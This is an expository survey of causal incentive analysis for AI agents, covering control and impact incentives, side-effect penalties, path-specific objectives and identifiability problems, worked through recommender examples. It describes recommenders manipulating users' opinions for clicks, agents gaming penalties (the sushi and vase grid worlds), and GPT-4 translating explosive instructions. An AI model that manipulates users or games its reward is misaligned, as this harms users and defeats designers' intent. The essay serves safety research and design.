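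Because an AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues propose guaranteeing the outcome and observing whether the system acts differently. They apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. An agent that had trained with the coin always at the far end kept running there even when researchers put the coin in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent that had trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had the coin.

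The test matches the definition only if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems can violate these conditions, and the test can then mislead. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. A more natural explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look dangerous.

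### Impact incentives

Bob has no control incentive on Alice's car, yet the car burns whenever he does what is best for him. Carey defines the *impact incentive* to cover such cases. It requires a baseline policy $\pi'$, a measure $\delta$ of the distance between two values of a variable, and a threshold $c > 0$. There is an impact incentive on $W$ if the average distance exceeds the threshold under every optimal policy $\pi$:

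$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta(W_{\pi},\, W_{\pi'})\,\big] \;>\; c$$

In the panda example, let the baseline be the cat plan, and let the distance be 1 if a visitor's opinion differs between the two plans and 0 otherwise. The average distance is 0.4, so there is an impact incentive on opinion for any threshold below 0.4.

A diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if the variable and some utility node both lie downstream of the decision. This graphical criterion is wider than the one for control because the path to the utility need not pass through the variable. If the variable is not downstream, it has the same value under every policy. If no utility node is downstream, all policies are equally good, so the baseline is optimal and has no impact. If both are downstream, we can build a model in which each copies the decision, and the best decision then changes the variable.

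A path-specific objective cannot rule out impact in this way. The recommender's choice can still affect visitors' opinions in the real world, and its score must also depend on that choice, or it would have no reason to choose well. The only graphs that guarantee no impact are those in which the agent cannot affect opinions or has nothing to optimise.

### Penalising change

Another way to protect a variable is to charge the agent for changing it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

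$$r(s_t, a_t) \;-\; \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the state $s_{t+1}$ has moved from a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the recommender loses 4 points for each visitor whose opinion differs from the one they would have had after seeing cats. The panda plan then scores $2.0 - 4 \times 0.4 = 0.4$, and the recommender shows cats.

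The agent now has a control incentive on opinion, because the penalty adds a path from the plan through opinion to the score. If visitors who saw cats came away with the opinions they would have had after seeing pandas, the cat plan's score would fall from 0.97 to −0.63. Carey points out that whenever a designer penalises impact on a variable the agent affects, the agent gains from controlling that variable to keep it near its baseline. The incentive appears even if the variable was previously only a side effect, like Alice's car.

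In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small grid worlds, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent that loses reward for irreversible departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt so that nobody can eat it. Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing solves this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi. But the same comparison causes a different problem in a second grid world, where the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt and break. The agent rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

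Krakovna and colleagues compare each state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at only its latest step. The agent is then penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it later. This comparison alone would miss delayed effects, such as those of placing a vase on the belt, so they also simulate what would happen next from both states. If the distance measure recorded only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases would be no larger than for breaking one, so they instead average the loss of access over all possible states.

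The recommender could interfere like the sushi agent if it were penalized for any change from the opinion a visitor arrived with. In the example where friends' videos make three in ten visitors fond of pandas, the cat plan would lose 1.2 points for changes it did not cause, so the recommender would hide the videos if the site allowed it to. A recommender with a path-specific objective would gain nothing from hiding them, because the videos' real effect on opinion does not enter its score.

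Whether that is a reason to prefer the path-specific objective depends on the problem. Carey recommends one when designers worry that the recommender will manipulate its users but want to leave them free to discover new interests for themselves. He recommends a penalty when political content creators are drawing users into extremism and the designers want the recommender to resist by suppressing their posts. The purpose of the penalty here is the kind of interference that was a fault in the sushi restaurant. Krakovna and colleagues' repair would therefore be wrong for this case, because an agent penalized only for changes caused by its own latest action has no reason to oppose changes caused by others.

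With the penalty, the designer also has to decide which opinions to defend, how to measure departures from them, and how many clicks should offset one changed opinion. Designers might be able to make these judgements for violent extremism but not for ordinary party politics.

### Stability

A path-specific objective allows the delicate state to drift, so it is safe only if the state is stable, meaning that undirected side effects are unlikely to harm it. Such objectives therefore suit systems that can withstand accidents but not attacks. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is stable but easy to manipulate to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They also give an example from computing, where making users type out a command before they delete their files prevents accidents but won't stop an attacker,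 whereas a secret password guards against both.

Their example of an unstable system is a recommender whose user, given their current views, is most interested in content that would radicalise them. To put numbers on it, suppose a news site offers five moderate articles or five partisan ones. Readers click a moderate article with probability 0.5 and a partisan one with probability 0.6. As with the pandas, one partisan click changes a reader's opinion permanently, and they click every partisan article after that.

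| Score | Cats | Pandas | Moderate articles | Partisan articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 0.97 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 3.0 |
| Clicks with opinion held fixed | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 1.38 |
| Clicks minus 4 per changed opinion | 0.97 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.6 |

With opinion held fixed, the recommender has no control incentive on it and does not intend to change it. It still shows the partisan articles because readers already prefer them, and it radicalises six readers in ten, as many as an ordinary recommender would. Holding opinion fixed protected visitors from the panda plan only because they arrived preferring cats.

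The two sites have the same causal influence diagram and differ in one probability, so the graph alone cannot show that holding opinion fixed is enough on one site and useless on the other. That depends on whether the content people already like best is also the content that changes them. Farquhar and colleagues connect this to Armstrong and Gorman's criticism of control incentives, which is that an agent may systematically influence a delicate state without any incentive to control it if the state and the utility carry information about each other.

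Farquhar and colleagues admit that stability is hard to establish. No number of harmless examples proves that a system is stable, since a single example of ordinary behaviour with a bad result would prove it unstable. A delicate state also can't be stable under *every* possible behaviour, because by definition some behaviour would harm it. The designer needs to know how the state responds to the behaviour this agent is likely to show, which is an empirical question and a matter of degree. They add that the earlier designs with held-fixed variables also rely on stability, though their designers had not acknowledged this.

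They think the assumption may be reasonable for things engineers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The second suggestion is more doubtful, since in the experiment on X the ranking of posts changed people's political views even though many other influences also shape them.

### A broader notion of incentive

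Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, take the drift on the simulated news site as a reason to define incentives more broadly. Let $\theta_t$ be a person's preferences at step $t$, and let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be a policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence preferences if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

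$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \;\neq\; P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

This is close to an impact incentive on preferences with inaction as the baseline, but it compares probabilities rather than individuals. Suppose half of a site's visitors would have become fond of pandas anyway, and the recommender puts those visitors off pandas while making the other half fond of them. Every visitor ends up with a different opinion than they would otherwise have had, but the probability that a visitor is fond of pandas is still one half, so this counts as a change only under Carey's definition.

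Carroll and colleagues base their argument on an agent rewarded only for the *entropy* of its policy, or how unpredictable its choices are. Its best policy is to choose at random. On the panda site, it would show pandas half the time and make 20% of visitors fond of them, whereas showing nothing would change no one's opinion. Opinion has no causal path to the score, so the agent has no control incentive on opinion, and by the usual account the changed opinions are an accident. Carroll and colleagues reply that the better the agent does on its objective, the more surely those opinions change, so the objective does create an indirect incentive to influence people.

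They are right that users have little reason to care whether a harmful change was accidental, and the partisan news site shows how much harm the narrower concept can miss. But their definition also covers trivial or welcome changes, such as a student's growing interest in a subject. It would make a poor rule for designers, because an agent forbidden to alter the course of anyone's preferences can often only stay inactive, as Carroll and colleagues found in most of their own examples.

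Unlike the broader concept, the narrower one also predicts how an agent will respond to protective measures. Suppose visitors to the panda site learn to resist changes of opinion. The random agent loses nothing, but an ordinary recommender's panda plan falls from 2.0 clicks to 0.66, so the recommender would gain from getting around their resistance. On the partisan site, a recommender with a path-specific objective radicalises most of its readers, but it would score the same 1.38 if they became immune, so it has no reason to stop anyone from helping them.

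## When the held-fixed counterfactual is unclear or cannot be measured

We could calculate the scores on the panda and partisan sites because we had written every function in the models. A company with a real recommender has only records of what visitors saw and did, and must use them to work out how visitors would have clicked if their opinions had stayed the same. Armstrong and Gorman argued in 2021 that this question can be ambiguous, and that the records may not be enough to answer it.

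### What "all else equal" leaves out

In their example, a mobile game matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, decides that the weapon made the difference, and buys one. The algorithm picks opponents to maximise what players spend, and changing how players rank the weapons serves that objective. They discuss the remedy Carey and colleagues had suggested for posts, which here means predicting purchases from the player's original ranking, all else equal.

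Suppose first that the opponent can carry either a plain longsword or a flashy sword that costs more and is no better. Both matches teach the player to fight with a sword, so they differ only in their effect on the ranking. A player with the original ranking has no reason to pay extra. The algorithm therefore gains nothing by choosing the match with the flashy sword, and the remedy works.

Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace, which is again no better than the longsword. A player who loses to a mace also begins to learn how to use one, so the match changes both the ranking and the player's skill. With illustrative prices of \$5 and \$20, the records look like this:

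| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player learns | Player's ranking afterwards | Player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | sword | original | \$5 |
| Mace | mace | mace overrated | \$20 |
| Mace | mace | original | never observed |

The remedy needs the number missing from the last row. That number is \$5 if players buy the weapon they rank highest, in which case the manipulation stops. It is \$20 if they buy the weapon they know how to use, in which case the algorithm keeps matching them against maces. The records fit both explanations equally well. Armstrong and Gorman compare the problem to a partial derivative, which has no meaning until we know which other variables stay constant.

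A learned model may also mix the two explanations. Let $R$ be 1 if the player overrates the mace and $K$ be 1 if the player has learned to use it, and suppose the model predicts spending as

$$5 + 15\,\big(wR + (1-w)K\big)$$

In the records, $R$ always equals $K$, so every value of $w$ fits equally well. Setting $R$ to 0 for the mace match gives a prediction of $5 + 15(1-w)$ dollars, compared with \$5 for the longsword match. The algorithm therefore ranks the mace match higher for any $w$ below 1. A fitting method that picks the smallest weights consistent with the data would set $w = 0.5$ and predict \$12.50 for the mace match.

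With enough players, a few will appear in the last row, but they will be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then choose everybody's opponents based on what the artist did.

Their formula for the remedy builds in this selection, because it uses the probability of each outcome among people who received the action and *happened to keep* the original value. On the panda site, the only visitors who see a panda and keep their old opinion are those who refused the first link, so the formula gives the panda plan a value of 0 clicks, whereas the nested counterfactual gave 0.66. The error happens to make cats look better here, but in the artist's case it makes the mace look better.

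### The replies

Everitt agreed that removing a control incentive does not rule out side effects, and said that control incentives are meant to capture an agent's instrumental goals. Armstrong thought the problem was more dangerous, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Everitt accepted that there might be some subtleties.

Armstrong's point holds for the model with $w = 0.5$. The incentive theorem applies to an agent that is optimal in a model with the true functions. If purchases really follow the ranking, this algorithm has the wrong function for purchases, and it attributes the money from the changed ranking to skill. Deleting the ranking's arrow from the diagram doesn't correct that mistake.

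Armstrong and Gorman's diagram lets a match affect purchases only through ranking and skill. Holtman objected that an opponent who robs the player also raises spending, because the player has to replace what was stolen. He restored a direct arrow from the match to purchases and added one from skill to ranking, to show why the two change together. A designer can then hold skill and ranking fixed, which removes the control incentive on both. The designer could separate out more channels and hold those fixed too, but Holtman points out that each step makes the algorithm worse at raising spending, until it would be simpler to pick opponents at random.

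Also holding skill fixed makes the missing number unnecessary, but it changes the objective. A game company might reasonably want credit for teaching people to use a mace, just as Farquhar and colleagues let their news site earn its users' loyalty.

Armstrong and Gorman prefer to hold fixed a random future event that is independent of everything the agent decides. Nothing else changes along with such an event, so "all else equal" is clear. The phrase is less clear for a player's ranking of weapons, because other things would change along with the ranking.

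Better data might still make the original remedy workable. The company could teach some players to use the mace in a tutorial, tell them truthfully that it is no better than the longsword, and see what they buy. In other cases, no experiment would be enough.

### A score that no experiment can determine

Suppose the panda site changes its layout so that every first link, cat or panda, opens a page with a panda video in the margin. Everyone who sees the video becomes fond of pandas. The cat plan still gets 0.97 clicks and the panda plan still gets 2.0. As before, we want to score the panda plan with each visitor's opinion held at the value it would have had under the cat plan.

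Consider the 40% of visitors who would click the first panda. Those who would also have clicked a first cat would have seen the video under the cat plan, so we treat them as fond of pandas and count five clicks. The rest would have left without seeing it, so we treat their opinion as unchanged and count 1.65 clicks on average. If a fraction $q$ of all visitors would click either animal, the score is

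$$5q + 1.65\,(0.4 - q)$$

To find $q$, we would have to know what the same visitor would do if the first link were a cat and if it were a panda, but each visitor sees only one first link. Experiments can establish that 50% click a cat and 40% click a panda, but $q$ could still be anywhere between 0 and 0.4.

| How a visitor's two possible first clicks are related | $q$ | Score of the panda plan | Plan chosen |
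|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who would click a panda would also click a cat | 0.4 | 2.0 | pandas |
| The two are unrelated | 0.2 | 1.33 | pandas |
| Nobody would click both | 0 | 0.66 | cats |

These three models predict the same results for every experiment on the plan, the first click, the opinion and the total. But the recommender's choice depends on which model is true, and it switches to pandas once $q$ exceeds about 9%.

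Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when this happens. They call a quantity *identifiable* from experiments if all models with the same graph and the same experimental results agree on its value. A path-specific effect is not identifiable if the graph contains a variable $W$, other than the action itself, with all of the following:

- a kept path from the action to $W$;
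- a kept path from $W$ to the outcome;
- a blocked path from $W$ to the outcome.

They call $W$ a *recanting witness*, because it has to take its value under the new action along one path and its value under the reference action along another. If there is no such variable and the noise terms are independent, the effect is identifiable. On the redesigned panda site, the witness is the first click. It affects the total along a direct path, which we keep, and along a path through opinion, which we block.

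The proof uses two models much like those in the table. In the first, changing the action changes the witness for every person, and in the second, for only one person in three. Every experiment gives the same results in both models, but with one path blocked, the probability of the outcome is 1 in the first model and 5/6 in the second.

A medical example from the same paper shows that the choice of which arrow to block can determine whether an effect can be measured. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose we want the drug's effect on survival with the arrow from antibiotics to survival blocked. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it also affects survival directly, so we cannot find the effect by experiment. If we instead block the arrow from painkillers to survival, we can find the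 effect by experiment, because headaches in this graph affect survival only through painkillers.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) correctly states that, without hidden variables, the effect is identifiable if and only if there is no witness. Farquhar and colleagues restate this condition with a stray "no" that reverses it, although their example fits the correct version.

The example is a decision process with two steps. Recall that $S$ is the robust part of the state and $Z$ the delicate part, and that the path-specific objective blocks every arrow from $S$ into a later $Z$. Then $S_1$ is a recanting witness:

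$$\underbrace{A_0 \to S_1 \to \text{reward}}_{\text{kept}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{S_1 \to Z_2 \to \text{reward}}_{\text{blocked}}$$

The problem disappears when there is only one step, because the single blocked arrow, $A_0 \to Z_1$, starts at the action itself. Avin and colleagues show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows out of the action. But path-specific objectives were meant for agents that act over many steps, such as a recommender whose links today affect its users' opinions next week, and experiments are not enough for these agents.

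Hidden common causes make the problem harder. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) extends the condition to groups of variables that share unmeasured causes, so that a whole group can serve as the witness.

A recanting witness is a problem because the held value comes from a second run of the model, under the default action. If the designer changes the baseline and fixes opinion at the value it had when the visitor arrived, the score needs only one run, and the panda plan scores 0.66 whatever $q$ is. In Pearl's terms, this replaces a natural effect with a controlled one. Avin and colleagues would count the new score as identifiable, but they assume that experimenters can set any variable in the graph, and nobody can set a visitor's opinion of pandas at will.

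### The dispute over cross-world counterfactuals

Even without a recanting witness, measuring a natural effect requires an assumption that some statisticians reject. Take a graph in which smoking $X$ affects heart attacks $Y$ both directly and by raising blood pressure $Z$. To find the risk for smokers if their blood pressure were what it would have been without smoking, Pearl combines the results of two ordinary experiments:

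$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y_{1,\,Z_0}\,] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid do(X=1, Z=z)\,]\; P(Z = z \mid do(X=0))$$

When friends' videos made three in ten visitors fond of pandas, the same formula gave $0.7 \times 0.66 + 0.3 \times 2.0 = 1.06$. That calculation assumed that the visitors whom the videos would make fond of pandas under the cat plan respond to a first panda link the same way as everyone else. This is a *cross-world* assumption, because it relates what a person would do under one action to what would happen to the same person under another.

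Structural causal models include such assumptions automatically, since their noise terms are independent. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) compares them with weaker causal models that make the same predictions about every experiment on the graph's variables but do not imply the formula. To check the formula directly, we would have to stop a person from smoking, record their blood pressure, return them to their earlier state, which is usually impossible, and then make them smoke while holding their blood pressure at the recorded level.

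Critics who follow Karl Popper's view of science conclude that a theory with such consequences is not scientific, because no experiment could refute them. Robins and Richardson name the statistician Philip Dawid among these critics, but don't take sides. They point out that many ordinary causal claims can't be tested in practice either, because the experiments would be unethical or infeasible, and that every experiment relies on the untestable assumption that its interventions are ideal.

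They also describe how the assumption could fail. Suppose the body produces a substance that lowers blood pressure by binding to a receptor that nicotine blocks. The substance also damages the arteries of the heart, but only with the help of a protein that appears in response to other chemicals in tobacco smoke. It therefore affects only blood pressure in non-smokers and only the arteries in smokers. Because it doesn't make blood pressure and heart attacks vary together in either group, experiments on smoking and blood pressure would not reveal the problem. But in someone who smoked tobacco without nicotine, the substance would affect both, and the formula would give the wrong risk.

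Researchers still rely on these assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes a method that assumes independence between variables in different counterfactual worlds. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) notes that estimating a path-specific effect that involves a recanting witness generally requires even stronger assumptions.

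Robins and Richardson consider two of these stronger assumptions, which correspond to rows of the panda table. One is that the witness's values under the two actions are independent, which gives 1.33. The other is *rank preservation*, which means that if one visitor is keener to click than another under cats, the same is true under pandas. This gives 2.0. Data cannot distinguish between the two assumptions, so Robins and Richardson advise against adopting them "blithely" just to get a number.

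### Splitting the action into parts

Pearl defended natural effects with a case where one of them matters. Suppose a company is about to sell nicotine-free cigarettes, and we want to predict how many of the people who smoke them will have heart attacks. If nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in the smoke affects blood pressure, the answer is the natural effect in the formula above.

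Robins and Richardson noticed that this story describes an ordinary experiment, one that divides smoking into two components, nicotine and everything else. These always occur together in the existing data, but a manufacturer could separate them. If the causal graph with the two components is right, the formula follows without any cross-world assumption. Researchers can also test the formula once the new cigarettes exist by assigning people to smoke them, and the trial would reveal the error if the body did produce the troublesome substance.

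To do the same for a recommender, we would have to find parts of a link that the site can change separately. On the original panda site, a link has a headline, which attracts the click, and a post, which changes the visitor's opinion. The site could put panda headlines on posts about cats and show them to a random sample of visitors. Nobody would become fond of pandas, so the average should be 0.66 clicks, the score we had to calculate from an imagined opinion before.

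This works only if the post affects later clicks solely through the visitor's opinion of pandas. People who click on a panda and get a cat will probably trust the next headline less, so the trial would partly measure the effect of misleading them. A designer still learns from the exercise what holding opinion fixed would mean in practice and which assumption to worry about.

On the redesigned site, the obvious part to separate is the video in the margin. The panda plan gets 2.0 clicks with the video and 0.66 without it. These are the two ends of the range in the table, and we can't tell from the experiment where between them the held-fixed score lies. Splitting the action lets us choose what each arrow *out of the action* carries, but the arrow we need to block starts at the first click. For some visitors, we would have to treat the same click as having happened when we count clicks and as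 not having happened when we work out opinion. Robins and Richardson reach the same conclusion for a medical graph with a recanting witness. None of the three ways for nicotine and the other components to affect the witness makes the effect identifiable.

Some actions may have no separable parts. In Robins and Richardson's hardest example, nicotine acts on the neck and the heart through the same kind of receptor, and the body also makes nicotine. Separating the two effects would take a microscopic cage around certain cells in the neck and a chemical tag on the nicotine in cigarettes, so that the cage caught only the tagged nicotine. Robins and Richardson say a critic could reject the effect as meaningless, while others might think the critic lacked imagination. A political article may present the same difficulty if people click on it for the very argument that changes their minds. It is hard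 to say what that article would be like if it attracted the same readers but persuaded none of them.

### Simulators and preference models

Farquhar and colleagues compute their objective in simulation because experiments on people are not enough. The designer can return a simulated visitor to an earlier state and so run the same visitor through both plans.

The simulator gives an answer because its author has already assumed how each visitor's response to a cat relates to their response to a panda. Suppose the author draws one random number per visitor for the first link, and counts a click if the number is below 0.5 for a cat or below 0.4 for a panda. Everyone who would click a panda would then also click a cat, and on the redesigned site the panda plan scores 2.0. If the author instead draws a separate random number for each animal, the plan scores 1.33. Both programs match the site's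 records perfectly, and few programmers would realize that choosing between them means making an assumption about visitors.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates can be inaccurate, but point out that all of them remove the control incentive. A simulator error can still make the recommender show pandas, as both of these programs do. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest that milder assumptions might give upper and lower bounds on the effect. In this example the bounds are 0.66 and 2.0, and the cat plan's 0.97 lies between them, so the bounds are not enough to choose between the plans.

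The designer can also define the score differently, by drawing each visitor's opinion at random from those that visitors hold under the default plan, rather than using the opinion that particular visitor would have held. Half of the visitors become fond of pandas under the cat plan, so the panda plan scores $0.5 \times 2.0 + 0.5 \times 0.66 = 1.33$. This score needs no cross-world assumption. Robins and Richardson discuss an effect of this kind, which Vanessa Didelez and colleagues had also called a natural direct effect, and insist that it is a different quantity from Pearl's. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) offers another definition, under which path-specific effects are identifiable even when there is a recanting witness. Like the agent that ignored a coin it had seen land, random draws have the disadvantage of discarding what the agent knows about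 the individual case, except for whatever the designer conditions on.

Carey and colleagues proposed a simpler approach for recommenders, in which the prediction model is trained on data from users who each saw only one post. On the original panda site, 40% of such users would click a panda if shown one. The model would extrapolate to $0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots + 0.4^5 = 0.66$, which is correct for that site. On a real site, people might tire of pandas by the fifth link without changing their opinion of them, and the model would miss that. Holtman thinks the approach would work, but would leave so little training data that recommendations could become much worse.

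All these methods also need a way to observe the variable they hold fixed. On the simulated news site, Farquhar and colleagues could use users' exact interests in the objective because the program stored them. A real site would have to infer interests from clicks, and the researchers list the difficulty of observing beliefs among the obstacles to using their method.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and others, 2022) describes an approach that seems promising. It trains a model on records of past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. The approach assumes that the records contain enough information to show how preferences change, and that the same patterns will hold under the new system. The predictions were good in tests on simulated users, whose true preferences were known.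 Recommenders penalised for shifting preferences too far avoided manipulation and still got engagement.

A company could check part of such a model by running the default recommender for a random group of users and surveying them afterwards. This would test the predicted preferences under the default, but it would not show which of those users would have clicked the first panda.

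## The argument that the diagram only moves the arbitrary choice

Every method for computing a held-fixed score starts from a diagram that already has a node for the visitor's opinion, and somebody had to decide to put it there. A sceptic can therefore accept all the theorems about incentives and path-specific objectives and still object that they don't help anyone decide what to hold fixed. The objection goes as follows:

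1. Whether an agent has an incentive on a variable depends on how we draw the diagram.
2. Competent modellers can draw several acceptable diagrams of the same physical system.
3. Some of these diagrams disagree about the agent's incentives.
4. Nothing in the theory of incentives selects one diagram over the others.

The sceptic concludes that designers still make an arbitrary choice, but they now choose a diagram instead of variables and then apply mathematics to it.

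Incentives depend on the diagram by definition, since a control incentive is a difference between two averages in one causal model. But an ordinary recommender that has learned to show pandas will show them however we draw the diagram, so a bad diagram only misleads the people who study it. With a path-specific objective, the diagram determines the score that the recommender learns from, so a different drawing can produce a recommender that behaves differently. The objection is therefore more serious for path-specific objectives than for incentive analysis. Farquhar and colleagues accept part of the objection. They list the need to define the graph's nodes among the obstacles to using their method, and say it is "unclear how to carve up reality" in real settings.

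### One learner, two diagrams

Carey's thesis contains an example, suggested by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which an incentive appears or disappears depending on how the diagram is drawn. The example concerns *Q-learning*, in which a system learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The system's action affects the next state of its environment, which affects its reward.

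The same machine can be drawn in two ways. If we draw the whole system as the agent, a path leads from its decision through the next state to the reward, so the diagram admits a control incentive on that state. But we could also count only the last step of the program as the agent, the step that compares the estimates and picks the largest. Its utility is then the estimate itself, a number in the computer's memory. The decision still changes the next state, but the next state has no effect on that number, so the diagram admits no control incentive on that state.

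A panda recommender of this kind would have two numbers in memory, 0.97 for cats and 2.0 for pandas. The recommender as a whole has a control incentive on opinion, because the panda plan gets only 0.66 clicks without its influence on opinion. The step that compares the two numbers has no such incentive, because 2.0 would still be in memory without that influence. A designer who drew only the comparing step would find no incentive to block, and the recommender would keep changing opinions. Carey warns that such influence can be closely fitted to the system's goal even though it is classed as a side effect in the diagram.

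It is less clear that the two diagrams contradict each other, because each is right about a different period. Suppose visitors learn overnight to resist changes of opinion. The next morning, the recommender still has 2.0 in memory and still shows pandas, as expected from the diagram of the comparing step. After a few weeks of disappointing results, training lowers the number to 0.66 and the recommender switches to cats, as expected from the diagram of the whole learner. Designers who worry about manipulation usually want to know what training will lead the system to do, so they have good reason to draw the whole learner.

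### Taste or knowledge

Modellers can also agree on the graph and its functions but disagree about what to call a node. Suppose the panda site has a rule that its recommender may benefit from teaching visitors something, but not from changing their tastes. One modeller says that a visitor who has clicked a panda link has acquired a taste for pandas, while another says that the visitor has learned that the site's panda posts are worth reading.

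| Name for the change in $O$ | Treatment under the site's rule | Score of the panda plan | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | held at its value under cats | 0.66 | cats |
| Knowledge | counts towards the score | 2.0 | pandas |

Armstrong and Gorman's player changed in two ways at once, by learning to use a mace and by coming to overrate it. In the recommender example, there is only one change, but it can be described in two ways, and what the recommender does depends on which description is used.

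No experiment on the plan, the first click, $O$ and the total can show which modeller is right, because both modellers make the same predictions about all four. A wider experiment might, if the site waited until visitors had clicked their first panda and then told a random sample of them, truthfully, that somebody else had written the remaining panda posts. If visitors had only learned that the first writer was good, they should go back to clicking pandas 40% of the time, and the panda plan would average 0.66 clicks. If they had become fond of pandas, they should keep clicking everything, and the average would stay at 2.0.

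An average of 1.33 would suggest that about half of the visitors had changed in each way. The designer could then draw taste and knowledge as separate nodes and hold only taste fixed. Pandas would win if knowledge accounted for more than about 23% of the changes. The dispute began over a word, but it is now largely about a percentage that the site can estimate.

Some of the dispute may remain whatever experiments show. For example, a visitor who has never read anything about pandas might enjoy the first post and want more. This visitor may have acquired a new taste or discovered one they already had. The announcement about the writer can't be used to tell which, since the visitor would keep clicking in either case. The modellers might even agree about everything the visitor would do in any circumstances and still disagree about whether the recommender had changed what the visitor wants. They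 would then be arguing about which kinds of influence are acceptable, which can't be settled with a causal model.

### What experiments can settle

Defenders of the diagrams can reply that arrows are factual claims, so some of the sceptic's "acceptable" diagrams are simply wrong. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* gives a small example. An agent sets $D$ to 0 or 1, the variable $X$ copies $D$, and two modellers propose different functions for the utility:

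$$U = X + D \qquad\qquad \text{or} \qquad\qquad U = 2D$$

Only the sum requires an arrow from $X$ to $U$. The two models produce the same values under every policy. If the agent picks 0, $X$ and $U are both 0$, and if it picks 1, $X$ is 1 and $U$ is 2. Neither a record of the agent's behaviour nor an experiment that sets $D$ at random can therefore show which model is right.

The models nevertheless imply different incentives. The agent does best by picking 1. If it picked 1 but $X$ took the value it would have had under 0, the utility would fall from 2 to 1 in the model with the sum but stay at 2 in the other. The agent therefore has a control incentive on $X$ only if the model with the sum is correct. Both drawings count as causal influence diagrams under some older definitions, which is why Everitt and colleagues adopted a stricter one.

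To find out which drawing is correct, somebody has to set $X$ to 0 while keeping $D$ at 1 and see whether $U$ falls. If $D$ is the choice to show pandas and $X$ is the resulting fondness, this tests whether fondness produces any of the clicks. A site could investigate that by putting panda headlines on posts about cats.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of test into a procedure for finding all the arrows among a given set of variables. For each pair, the experimenter fixes every other variable, changes one member of the pair and checks whether the other responds. If the experimenter can set every variable and repeat the experiments as often as necessary, this always finds the correct graph. A real site could not carry out the whole procedure, because nobody can set a visitor's opinion at will, but the question of which graph is correct can still have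 a definite answer.

The procedure needs a starting list of variables, which the experiments don't supply. The panda model gives the same results with or without $O$. Leaving $O$ off the list reduces the number of arrows the procedure finds from six to three, but those three are all correct. Both diagrams pass, but only the one with $O$ lets a designer hold opinion fixed.

Programs that learn causal graphs from data have the same limitation. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) points out that the graph can change if researchers exclude a variable, recode the items of a questionnaire or divide a continuous quantity into categories. It recommends that AI agents help prepare the data, but that each graph come with a record of the choices behind it.

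Experiments can therefore settle disagreements about arrows, at least in principle. They leave open which variables to include and how finely to divide them.

### Rules for choosing variables

Some lists of variables are still worse than others. The philosopher James Woodward has proposed criteria for choosing among them, including that an intervention on a variable should have a definite effect and that we should be able to set each variable independently of the rest. Total cholesterol is a standard example of a poor choice, because raising it has no definite effect on the heart. The effect depends on which kind of cholesterol has gone up.

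Kenton and colleagues offer similar advice to people who draw diagrams of agents:

- A variable should represent something we are concerned with, either because an agent can use it to influence the world or because it is valuable in itself.
- It should be clear how to measure the variable and how to set it.
- Its possible values should cover every case and should not overlap.
- No value of one variable should rule out a value of another by definition.

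The last rule excludes a diagram with one node for a visitor's opinion of pandas and another for whether the visitor likes any animal at all, because a visitor who likes pandas cannot dislike every animal.

Woodward's demand for a definite effect also helps decide whether taste and knowledge need separate nodes. Suppose some visitors who click a panda acquire a taste and others acquire knowledge. If a single node covers both, the effect of setting it to "fond" depends on which one we produce, since only the knowledge loses its effect when the site changes writers. The diagram with two nodes is then better, whatever the modeller's personal style. This partly answers the sceptic, because it gives competent modellers a reason to agree.

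The diagram doesn't determine where modelers should stop dividing preferences into separate variables. A taste for pandas might divide into a liking for the animals and a liking for light entertainment, and some intervention will affect the two differently.

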